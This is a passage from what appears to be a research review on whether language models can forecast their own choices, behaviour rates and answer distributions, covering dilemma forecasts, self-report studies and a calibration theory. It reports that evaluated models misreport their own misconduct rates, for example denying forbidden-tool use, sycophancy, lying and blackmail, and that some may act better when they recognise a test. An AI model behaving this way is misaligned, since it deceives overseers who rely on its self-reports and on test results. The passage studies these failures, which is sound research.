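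- The immediate answer, *p\**. The model states its probabilities of taking each action, again with only the two numbers. This shows how well the model's first reaction already matches its conclusion.

The reasoned distribution may differ from the distribution of the model's answers, because the model never has to choose an action. A model that ends every reasoning text by giving A a probability of 0.7 might still choose A every time if it had to act, as GPT-4o always chose the more likely option when Jang and colleagues asked for a 70/30 split. Averaging the runs also hides how much they differ. Ten runs that each end at 0.5 have the same average as five that end at 1 and five that end at 0, but the conclusion depends on the reasoning text only in the second case. Most generations in the benchmark used temperature 0, and if the reasoned runs did too, they would have varied little.

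The researchers score the forecast and the immediate answer by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reasoned distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here *q* is the distribution being scored. The divergence is zero if *q* equals *p* and has no upper limit. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 after reasoning, forecasts that probability as 0.8, and gives A a probability of 0.95 when it answers immediately.

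| | Action A | Action B | Divergence from reasoned (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned | 0.70 | 0.30 | – |
| Forecast | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Immediate | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

For the immediate answer, the two terms are 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.95), or −0.31, and 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.05), or 0.78. The forecast is 2.5 times closer than the immediate answer to the reasoned probability, but its divergence is more than ten times smaller because the measure penalizes confident errors heavily. The divergence would have been infinite if the immediate answer had given B a probability of zero.

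### Forecasts by GPT 5.2

For OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the forecasts were on average much closer to the reasoned distribution than the immediate answers were. The researchers varied the model's reasoning effort from none to extra high and plotted the mean divergences without giving the values. They conclude that this "definitively shows" that models have access to their long-term behaviour before they reason. They describe the results as particularly striking in certain large models, so GPT 5.2 may not be typical.

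A forecast of a model's moral judgment can be accurate without accounting for the model's reasoning, because reasoning often leaves the judgment unchanged. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. The majority verdict from three samples changed in 1% of scenarios for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. Verdicts may change more often on dilemmas chosen for being controversial. The models disagreed on 21 of Madur's scenarios when they answered immediately, and reasoning changed the level of agreement on 14 of those.

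A model's activations may also encode its final answer before it starts reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the activations of five small models at the last token before the reasoning. On judging whether a social interaction was acceptable, the probes separated eventual "yes" answers from "no" answers with a score of at least 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models judged only 81 to 89% of these cases correctly after reasoning, so a probe that detected the correct answer instead of the model's own would probably have scored lower. On logical deduction, where most of the models gained more from reasoning, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, also found that before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, a probe could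 sometimes predict whether it would call an external tool.

If the answer is already present before reasoning, the model's immediate answer should also be close to its final one. These findings help explain how a forecast could be accurate, but not why GPT 5.2's forecasts were more accurate than its immediate answers.

### More careful answers or more cautious ones

One possible reason is that the forecasting prompt makes the model answer more carefully. It mentions detailed, step-by-step reasoning and tells the model to focus on its biases. The model might then give more weight to considerations it would neglect at first, and so reach a better answer to the dilemma without predicting anything about itself. The paper prints two versions of the immediate-answer prompt, and only one tells the model to think carefully through the scenario, which would partly control for this effect. A more direct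 control would ask the model to weigh both sides and answer at once, with no mention of a future self.

The forecasts may also have been closer to the probabilities after reasoning just because they were less extreme. Suppose a model's immediate answer always gives 0.95 to one action. In nine dilemmas out of ten it gives the same probability after reasoning, and in the tenth it gives 0.95 to the other action. The immediate answers then have a mean divergence of 0.38 bits, all of it from the tenth dilemma. If the model lowers every 0.95 to 0.85 when it forecasts, the mean divergence falls to 0.30 bits, although these forecasts contain no information about which dilemma's answer will change after reasoning.

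A model could easily hedge in this way because the prompt asks about an outcome it doesn't yet know. Averaging ten forecasts that disagree would have the same effect. To rule this out, the researchers could have moved every immediate answer toward 0.5 by the same proportion and checked whether the forecasts were still closer to the choices made after reasoning. They could also have looked only at dilemmas where reasoning reversed the model's preference, since a hedged copy of the immediate answer would still predict the wrong action there.

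### Attention in Qwen3-32B

To find out why the forecasts were closer, the researchers examined an open model, Qwen3-32B. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer to see which answer scores highest there. In their example, the forecasting run and the immediate run diverged at layer 60, near the end of the network.

They then looked at attention, the mechanism by which the network draws information from earlier tokens. At each position, attention assigns the tokens read so far weights that sum to 1. The last token's weight on itself was 0.059 in the immediate run but only 0.008 in the forecasting run, where the rest of its attention was also more spread out. The entropy of the attention weights was on average 0.53 higher in the forecasting runs, and this difference was consistent across dilemmas (*p* < 10⁻¹²). Inserting the forecasting run's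 attention pattern into the immediate run accounted for 23.9% of the shift between A and B.

Naphade and colleagues call this "attention diffusion" and conjecture that it makes the model analyze the dilemma more broadly and carefully, as written reasoning would. If so, it supports the explanation that the prompt improves the model's answer. It is not evidence that the network represents its future conclusion as a separate fact it can look up.

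Prompt length could also account for some of the increase in entropy. The forecasting prompt is 40 to 50 words longer than the immediate one, so attention can spread over more tokens. If attention were perfectly even, lengthening a prompt from 200 to 250 tokens would alone raise the entropy by 0.32 bits. The analysis also measures whether the network leans toward the letter A or B, whereas GPT 5.2's forecasts were written probabilities.

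### Comparison with other models

The paper's main evidence for privileged access is a test that compared each model's score at predicting itself with the average score of other models at predicting it. Models generally predicted themselves better, with *p* = 0.021, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This result pools all four tasks, so it doesn't establish an advantage on the dilemmas alone. The other three tasks were predicting a particular word of a response, identifying which of several similar prompts had produced a text, and guessing a secret word from clues the model had written itself. GPT 5.2 is not among the eleven models the paper lists for these experiments.

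On the dilemma task, scores ranged from 54.1% for Hermes 4 405B to 70.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o at 63.0%. The paper gives no formula for converting divergences into these percentages. It isn't clear that they measure self-prediction either. The table of scores has a separate row labelled "Self Introspection", and the text describes Qwen3 235B as much worse than the others at predicting itself, although its dilemma score in the table is the third highest of ten. One reading is that each model's row shows how well it forecasts models in general, while the separate row is the average for models forecasting themselves. The comparison would then look like this:

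| Task | Average of the ten named models | "Self Introspection" row |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| Dilemmas | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| Identifying the prompt | 43.4% | 39.1% |
| Guessing from clues | 95.3% | 94.4% |

On this reading, self-prediction had its largest advantage on the dilemmas, at about six points, and a disadvantage on two of the other tasks.

Even a clear advantage on the dilemmas would be weak evidence of privileged access. None of the prompts printed in the paper names another model, so the "other" models were apparently predicting their own conclusions, which the researchers then scored against the target model's. If one model favours A and another favours B, both before and after reasoning, each will predict its own choice better than the other model does, simply because its prediction reflects its own opinion. Such cases were common because the filter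 kept only dilemmas on which three models disagreed. Two of those three, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were also among the models tested and had the second- and third-lowest scores on the dilemmas.

A fairer outside predictor would be given information about the target, such as its immediate answers to the same dilemmas. If that predictor could forecast the distribution after reasoning as well as the target could, the target's forecast would add nothing to its immediate answers. The experiment also lacks the generic question about AI agents that Blandfort and Pawar used as a control. That control matters because the prompt's question is about the model's tendencies "as an AI model", which the model could answer by predicting how AI systems in general resolve dilemmas.

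The paper says its comparison extends "Kadavath et al., 2024", which it credits with showing that models can be trained to predict their own behavior and that they do so better than other models can predict it. This reference appears to be a mistake, because its title does not seem to match any published paper and it has a placeholder instead of an identifying number. The findings match those of Binder and colleagues, whom the paper cites separately. With that study as the source, the comparison looks less like a replication, because the advantage there appeared mainly after self-prediction training, which the models in Introspect-Bench did not receive.

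### Learning to name a first word

Naphade and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could teach self-prediction as a by-product. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions from a public dataset, training it to use a randomly assigned word from a set of 50 as the first or second word of each response. The training examples contained no questions about the model itself. The researchers then asked the model questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" and limited its answers to the same 50 words. After training, the model was better at naming the word it had learned to produce for each prompt.

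The random assignment strengthens this design because general knowledge about AI systems or the question can't reveal which of 50 arbitrary words a model has learned to say. The forecasts followed the new behaviour, as they did when GPT-4o was trained on Claude's answers.

But the model could have succeeded by ignoring the question about itself. If training has linked a prompt to the word "river", repeating the prompt makes "river" more likely whatever question follows, and restricting the output to 50 words makes even a weak link visible. For this reason, Binder and colleagues had avoided asking for the answer itself. A useful control would have been to ask Qwen3-8B for another model's first word after the same prompt. If it still answered "river", its reply would reflect the learned association rather than a prediction about itself.

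## Predicting how often a model will behave in a given way

Each dilemma forecast concerned a single prompt, but a developer may want to know how often a model behaves in a given way across many conversations. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts of such rates on nine behavioural evaluations and twelve models from six companies. The twelve include six small or mid-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each counted twice because it was run with and without reasoning.

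### One evaluation from start to finish

The sycophancy evaluation uses 20 questions from each of the 57 academic subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. After the model answers a question, the user insists that a different option is correct. The researchers record the share of initially correct answers that the model changes. If a model gets 16 law questions right and then changes four of those answers, its rate for law is 25%.

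The model has to forecast this rate for each subject. It does so with one of three levels of information:

- **A description.** The prompt explains that the model has correctly answered a question in the subject and that the user disagrees. It then asks in how many of 100 such situations the model would switch to the user's answer.
- **Its own record.** The prompt gives the rates that the researchers measured for the model in other subjects.
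- **The exact items.** The prompt shows one of the actual questions along with the user's objection, and the model forecasts what it would do. The researchers repeat this for the 20 questions and average the forecasts.

Given the description, Llama 3.3 70B forecast a rate of 0% for every subject. When it saw the exact items, its forecasts correlated at 0.20 with its actual rates. The other models' average rates, which can be computed without querying Llama, correlated at 0.37 with Llama's actual rates.

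### Scoring the forecasts

The main score is the Pearson correlation between the forecast rates and the measured ones. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast for subject *i*, $y_i$ is the measured rate, and bars mark averages over subjects, then:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Suppose a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in astronomy, 20% in law and 60% in philosophy, but forecasts 0%, 20% and 10%. The correlation between the forecast and actual rates is 0.19. The model correctly forecast the lowest rate for astronomy but missed that the rate for philosophy would be by far the highest.

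Adding 30 points to all three forecasts would leave the score unchanged, so the researchers also report the average error in percentage points. If a model gives the same forecast for every subject, the correlation is undefined, and they count it as zero.

The measured rates are noisy. If the true rate is 25%, a rate measured from 16 initially correct answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points. To estimate the noise ceiling, the highest correlation this noise allows, Blandfort and Pawar simulated measuring each model twice and correlated the two sets of simulated rates. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation, because both simulated sets contain noise, while a perfect forecast would be compared with only one noisy set. A correlation of 0.72, for example, gives a ceiling of 0.85. They dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71.

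### How much there is to know about one model

How much self-knowledge could add depends on the share of the reliable variation in a model's rates that is specific to that model. The researchers estimate it as follows:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for noise, and squaring converts the correlation into a share of variance.

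With an illustrative ceiling of 0.85, the share is 0.05 on the plain knowledge test and 0.38 on sycophancy. The other models' average correlates with a model's own rates at 0.83 on the knowledge test, where the rate is the model's accuracy in each subject, and at 0.67 on sycophancy. The estimates from the final test data were 0.62 for misuse of forbidden tools and 0.76 for discrimination.

The share depends on which models are in the pool. It is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could contribute, because a model may have stable quirks that depend on the wording of particular items and might not be able to report them.

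### The main correlations

The table shows the average correlation over all models and evaluations.

| Information given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Forecast from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (their answers about themselves) |
| The model's own record | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same record) |
| Exact items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (their answers about themselves) |

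More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself never gave the best one. Even with the exact items, the typical score was only 27% of the noise ceiling. Predictions based on the other models' measured behaviour scored much higher than any of these forecasts, at 0.53.

The 0.53 comes from measuring other models on the same conditions, so it is not a fair target for self-prediction, and Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as one. The 0.35 also has an advantage, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors. The fairest comparison is between the two questions that differ only in whether they ask about the model itself or about AI agents in general. Asking about the model itself changed the correlation by −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any benefit is probably small.

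An indirect question worked surprisingly well. The researchers described two situations and asked in which one the model would be more likely to act in the given way. The correlation was 0.22, nearly as high as with the exact items. They think this is partly because a model can compare two situations without acknowledging how often it acts that way.

Forecasts based on sampling could also be poor. In another method, an auxiliary model invented 25 scenarios from each description, and the researchers ran the target model twice on each scenario. The resulting rates had a correlation of only 0.14 with the target model's behaviour on the real items. The exception was a set of scenarios about blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction, where the correlation was 0.56, the highest of any method.

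The averages also hide large differences between evaluations. The next table compares forecasts made with the exact items.

| Behaviour whose rate the model forecasts | About itself | About AI agents in general | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating in decisions about people | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Answering knowledge questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
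| Giving in to a user's objection | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Making forbidden changes to airline bookings | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The general question's small overall lead comes from the forbidden-tool evaluation, where models nearly always deny that they would misbehave. Over the other eight evaluations, the two questions have the same simple average of about 0.26.

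The two airline evaluations are the most interesting exceptions. Much of their variation is specific to one model, and the question about the model itself did better by 0.20 on both. But each has only seven test conditions, so a single model's correlation would often be off by 0.4 by chance. Both also use the same recorded conversations, and the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, which makes any forecast harder.

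### Whose behaviour the answers fit

Blandfort and Pawar's identity-transfer test checks whether a model's forecasts fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour, as they should if the model draws on information about itself. With the exact items, a model's forecasts correlated with its own rates at 0.27 and with other models' rates at 0.25. In the data used to develop the methods, the advantage for a model's own rates was larger on the forbidden-tool evaluation (0.21) and the knowledge evaluation (0.17), but in the final test the advantages fell to −0.11 and 0.03.

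The researchers also gave six models one another's records. The correlation between forecast and actual held-out rates was 0.24 when a model forecast its own rates from its own record, and 0.25 when it forecast another model's rates from that model's record.

A model might answer the general question by imagining its own response and attributing it to AI agents in general, in which case the control would hide self-knowledge instead of removing it. To test this, the researchers rewrote the surrounding text so that "you" no longer appeared before the question. Asking about the model itself still gave no advantage, whether the model saw a description (a difference of +0.01) or the exact items (−0.01). This doesn't fully rule out the possibility, because the items themselves were unchanged and a model may still imagine answering them.

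When models in the development data forecast another named model's accuracy on the exact knowledge questions, their forecasts fitted their own behaviour (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). The models that Binder and colleagues trained on another model's answers had shown the same tendency. Blandfort and Pawar accept that this tendency is a kind of privileged information, but regard it as a by-product of processing the question rather than a report by the model about itself. The identity-transfer result suggests that this information added very little in the final test.

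One of two residual tests measures how well a model's forecasts predict its rates after removing what the other models' average explains. For forecasts made from a description, the remaining correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. For forecasts made with the exact items, it was 0.12, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.20, and it came mainly from discrimination and sycophancy. This second result is the paper's best evidence for some model-specific signal, but a model could also get this score by reading the items more perceptively than the pool's average reflects, without knowing anything about itself.

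The other, more direct test subtracts a model's answer about AI agents in general from its answer about itself. If asking about "you" brings in self-knowledge, this difference should be larger in situations where the model misbehaves more than other models do. In all four versions of the test, the correlations between this difference and how much more the model misbehaved than others were between −0.03 and +0.05, and none differed reliably from zero.

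### Denial and flattery

Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general changes its forecasts but doesn't make them more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when given a description and 9 points when given the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is desirable, they forecast higher rates for themselves.

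The more flattering prediction was sometimes more accurate. Given a description of a situation where they could choose a wrong answer for extra points, models underestimated how often they would do so by 2 percentage points on average, but overestimated how often AI agents in general would by 31.

Some of the difference may come from how a model interprets the question. It may read "Would you change your answer?" as asking for its policy and reply "I would not", but read a question about AI agents as asking for an estimate. In a comparison of six models that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents. Models also denied the bad behaviour more strongly when it was named more explicitly. One Gemini model's average forecast for choosing wrong answers fell from 75% to 0% after the prompt explained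 how the evaluation worked.

A model might know how often it behaves in a given way but misreport it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar used a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. They gave models lists of behaviours and asked only how many they would engage in, then compared the totals for lists with and without the behaviour being studied. The estimated rates had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. Other ways of reducing denials, such as asking in slang, worked for single models but not for the rest. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

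### Larger models and other studies

Larger models were not detectably better. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, the correlation for self-reports from a description was 0.02 higher for the three frontier models than for the smaller ones. The confidence interval, −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. With the exact items, the correlation was 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the smaller ones.

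Turning on reasoning improved forecasts from the exact items by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But it improved their answers about AI agents in general by more (0.26 and 0.28, respectively). The models seem to have become better at working out how an AI system would respond to an item.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn what AI assistants are like from text written about them, and that ordinary training never rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Quick experiments with newer models in *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) are consistent with this. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic's smallest tier, gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of AI capability. Letting models test themselves with code and web access barely changed their estimates.

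Most other comparisons also find a poor match between self-reports and behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), stronger agreement with a statement about a trait was sometimes associated with less of the corresponding behaviour in the same model. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on four tasks and found that, within one conversation, stated intentions matched behaviour about as well as they do in people. Across separate conversations, the match disappeared for behaviour that depends on context. Within one conversation, a model can read its earlier statements and act on them, so it can match them without using self-knowledge to predict its behaviour.

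### Training on the model's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. Given sample questions of one kind, each model learned to state how often it would answer "yes". The researchers then tested the models on new kinds of question and scored each model's forecast of its acquiescence gap, which is how much more often it affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". This gap varies between models much more than the raw rates do.

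Training changed the gap as well as the forecasts, so the researchers measured each model's behaviour again afterwards. The middle columns show the correlation between forecast and actual gaps.

| Model | Before training | After, with new behaviour | After, with old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
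| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The training examples describe the model's behaviour before training. If training changes that behaviour, a model that learns the examples perfectly will mispredict its new behaviour. Correcting this would require another round of measurement and training, which could change the behaviour again. The problem is clearest in Qwen, whose forecasts fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The paper describes Llama as partly forecasting its old behaviour too, but in these figures its forecasts fit the new behaviour much better.

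The gains mostly did not carry over to the nine evaluations. On discrimination, self-reports improved by 0.07 to 0.29 more than a forecast based only on other models. There was no consistent gain on the knowledge test or sycophancy.

The researchers also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, in which a model learns to predict a property of its response to one prompt. Llama's accuracy on held-out examples rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, against 43.2% for always guessing the most common value. But the training did little to teach the model how often it behaves in a given way. The correlation for its self-reported rates went from 0.18 to 0.19, and with the exact items it went from 0.45 to 0.50.

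### Rates and answer distributions

This also limits what the negative results imply about dispersion. Suppose two models each abandon 25% of their correct biology answers. One always gives in on the same quarter of the questions and never on the rest, while the other has a 25% chance of giving in on each question. On any single question, the entropy of the choice between giving in and standing firm is zero for the first model and 0.81 bits for the second.

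A model could therefore forecast its rate perfectly and still be unable to predict how much its answer to a single question would vary. It could also do the reverse. In the version with exact items, models forecast their behaviour on individual questions, but the researchers scored those forecasts only after averaging them by subject. One study gives some reason to expect better results for single questions. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and on unfamiliar topics the predictions tracked how concentrated each model's answers were.

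The evaluations also differ in how directly they test a model's ability to predict its own output. On the knowledge test, a model has to predict both what it will answer and whether that answer is right. Models could also recognize some of the more contrived scenarios as tests and behave better in them, which the controls can't detect.

### Why the dilemma forecasts looked better

Naphade and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about GPT 5.2, but the model only had to predict its response to the dilemma it was given. The training results suggest that this ability is separate from estimating a rate across situations.

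The controls differed too. Blandfort and Pawar would not have counted an improvement as self-knowledge if the dilemma prompt had also improved answers about AI agents in general, because the prompt could simply have made the model think more carefully.

Hedging can improve the divergence score that Naphade and colleagues used, but it doesn't change a correlation if every forecast moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion.

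Both actions in each dilemma were meant to be defensible, so models had little reason to deny that they would take either one. Most of the behaviour rates concerned misconduct, and models often predicted a rate of zero.

Finally, the sycophancy forecasts had to match what a model did when a user objected, while the dilemma forecasts only had to match probabilities the model wrote down.

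## The theory that pretraining teaches a model its own answer distribution

In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues published a theory that implies at least one exception to Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that ordinary training never rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, makes its consistency match its accuracy on many kinds of question. They expect this match wherever the model can easily predict its own answer distribution from the question, before it writes the first word.

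### Semantic calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. To apply this to free-form answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 responses to each question and use their collapsing function to group them by answer. For most mathematics prompts, the function extracts the final number by simple text matching. For trivia, a second language model reduces each response to a short standard form and judges which answers mean the same thing.

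They call the probability of the most common answer the model's "semantic confidence", which is its consistency. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its consistency is 70%, and likewise at every other level. If *c* is the consistency:

$$P(\text{most common answer is right} \mid c) = c$$

Calibration compares a model's answers with the truth, so measuring it involves no self-prediction. It also doesn't measure how the model divides the remaining probability, so it gives little information about entropy.

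### Why training should correct a miscalibrated model

Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on each question in a set, but that answer is right on only 60% of the questions. In pretraining, the loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Part of that loss depends only on whether the correct answer is the model's most common one. On these questions, that part averages −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696 nats. If the model lowered the probability of its most common answer to 0.6 and kept the relative probabilities of all other answers and phrasings the same, this part would fall to 0.673 nats. Training should make this change if it is easy to learn.

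This change is difficult because a model can only make it token by token. Suppose the most likely answer is Paris, and a response can start with "Paris", "The" or "Lyon". The table shows how the first-token probabilities must change to lower the total probability of the answer Paris from 0.7 to 0.6.

| First token | Chance that the response gives Paris | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
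| Paris | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| The | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lyon | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

To make these changes, the network needs to account for its overall consistency before it produces the first word, because answers with 90% consistency may need a different correction or none. It also needs the chance that each token leads to Paris. It doesn't need information about which answer is correct.

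In general, let *h* be the text so far, *t* a possible next token, and *g*(*h*, *t*) the chance that a response continuing this way gives the favourite answer. If the correction multiplies the probability of every text with that answer by *e* to the power τ(*c*) and then rescales, the new token probabilities are:

$$p'(t \mid h) \propto p(t \mid h)\,\left[1 + \left(e^{\tau(c)} - 1\right) g(h,t)\right]$$

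In the example, τ(0.7) is −0.44.

### Which steps are proved

A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind reduces its average loss (Theorem 7 of the paper). The proof uses the slope of the loss as the correction grows from zero. This slope is the average of τ(*c*) times the difference between *c* and 1 if the favourite answer is right, or between *c* and 0 if it is wrong. It is zero for every choice of τ only if accuracy equals consistency at every level. Because the loss is convex in the correction, a zero slope at the start means that no larger correction reduces the loss.

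The theory then assumes that pretrained models have already made every correction that is easy for them to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work on neural networks. They cite a proof of a weaker result: if small networks can express a set of corrections, minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves almost nothing to gain from those corrections. The claim that actual language model training achieves this is a conjecture.

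The last step in the argument is that the corrections are easy to learn when the model can easily predict its own answer distribution. Theorem 10 proves part of this. It shows that a small circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities from the original ones, the consistency before the response starts, and the chance of reaching the favourite answer after each token. It doesn't show that training would find this correction.

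From these steps, Nakkiran and colleagues derive what they call a heuristic claim that a pretrained model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it could easily learn to predict its own answer distribution from each question. To make this testable, they simplify the theory by considering only what the model can predict from the question, not after each later token, and by considering the whole answer distribution instead of only the consistency.

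The claim applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining data. For example, the paper exempts TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The argument also does not imply that a model's entire answer distribution will be calibrated, because the family of corrections this would require is too large to learn.

### Calibration of pretrained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory's predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five example answers to show the model whether to respond with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer. They measured calibration error as a smoothed average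 of the gap between consistency and accuracy.

Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers to hard questions vary enough. Answering in full sentences made little difference. This fits the theory, because a model can determine its answer before it determines the wording.

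These measurements slightly overstate consistency because the researchers used the same 50 samples to choose the most common answer and to measure its share. By a formula from Wang and colleagues, the bias is about 6 percentage points when only two answers occur and they are equally likely, and close to zero when one answer dominates. Some models that look calibrated on hard questions may therefore be a little underconfident.

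The result may not extend to other kinds of tasks. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) also mapped responses to classes and estimated the class probabilities by sampling. They found miscalibration across many tasks, including scoring texts and deciding whether to call a software tool.

### Instruction tuning

The theory predicts calibration only for training that minimizes log loss, as pretraining does. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses uses the same loss, but reinforcement learning and preference training don't. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated and typically overconfident.

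They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. The third, which had also gone through direct preference optimization, was much worse. The theory predicts this pattern, though the evidence comes from a single family of models. The abstract of the 2026 conference version by Nakkiran and colleagues attributes the loss of calibration to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, whereas the earlier abstract named reinforcement learning. The type of procedure seems to matter, since the Mistral model fine-tuned only on example responses was still fairly well calibrated.

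Instruction tuning has a similar effect on one-token answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the probabilities that six open models gave to the four options of MMLU questions. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the pretrained versions and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned ones. It rose to 0.22 when the instruction-tuned models received the questions in their usual chat format. Accuracy nevertheless improved at each step.

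### Reasoning before the answer

The theory also predicts that chain-of-thought reasoning can make a model miscalibrated, because the model often can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it. On the mathematics datasets, pretrained models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder set. The theory explains why these models need not be calibrated, but not why they are underconfident in some cases and overconfident in others.

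Two later studies are more favourable to reasoning. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long responses to scientific and mathematical questions. They found that consistency was well calibrated in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, although token probabilities often collapsed onto one option after instruction tuning. For multiple-choice questions, they had models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, so those answer distributions had only two classes. One of their summary measures, the correlation between consistency and accuracy across bins, could be perfect even if a model were right only half as often as its consistency implied. However, they also report calibration plots in which consistency and accuracy were well aligned.

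*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares models that process images and text, with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved the calibration of consistency in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed the comparison. Gemma 3 4B was badly calibrated on visual mathematics problems without reasoning. Reasoning reduced its error from 0.52 to 0.27, which is still large.

Neither study refutes the theory. Müller and colleagues left pretrained models out of their consistency experiment, and the theory allows instruction-tuned or reasoning models to be calibrated for other reasons. Because it allows this, finding that such a model is miscalibrated supports the theory only weakly. Its predictions about pretrained models are easier to prove wrong, so they test it better.

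Reasoning can also change what consistency indicates. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to agree when reasoning was on. For the 8B model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers agreed rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, by a factor of 2.7 on average, so it could improve or worsen calibration overall.

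### Training a model to give its own answer distribution

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory's condition more directly by training models to predict their own answer distributions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and adds a small adjustment to each weight matrix *W*:

$$W' = W + UV$$

Training changes only *U* and *V*. In this experiment, *U* had eight columns and *V* had eight rows. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, that means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. If such a small adjustment is enough, the original network probably already computed most of what the task requires.

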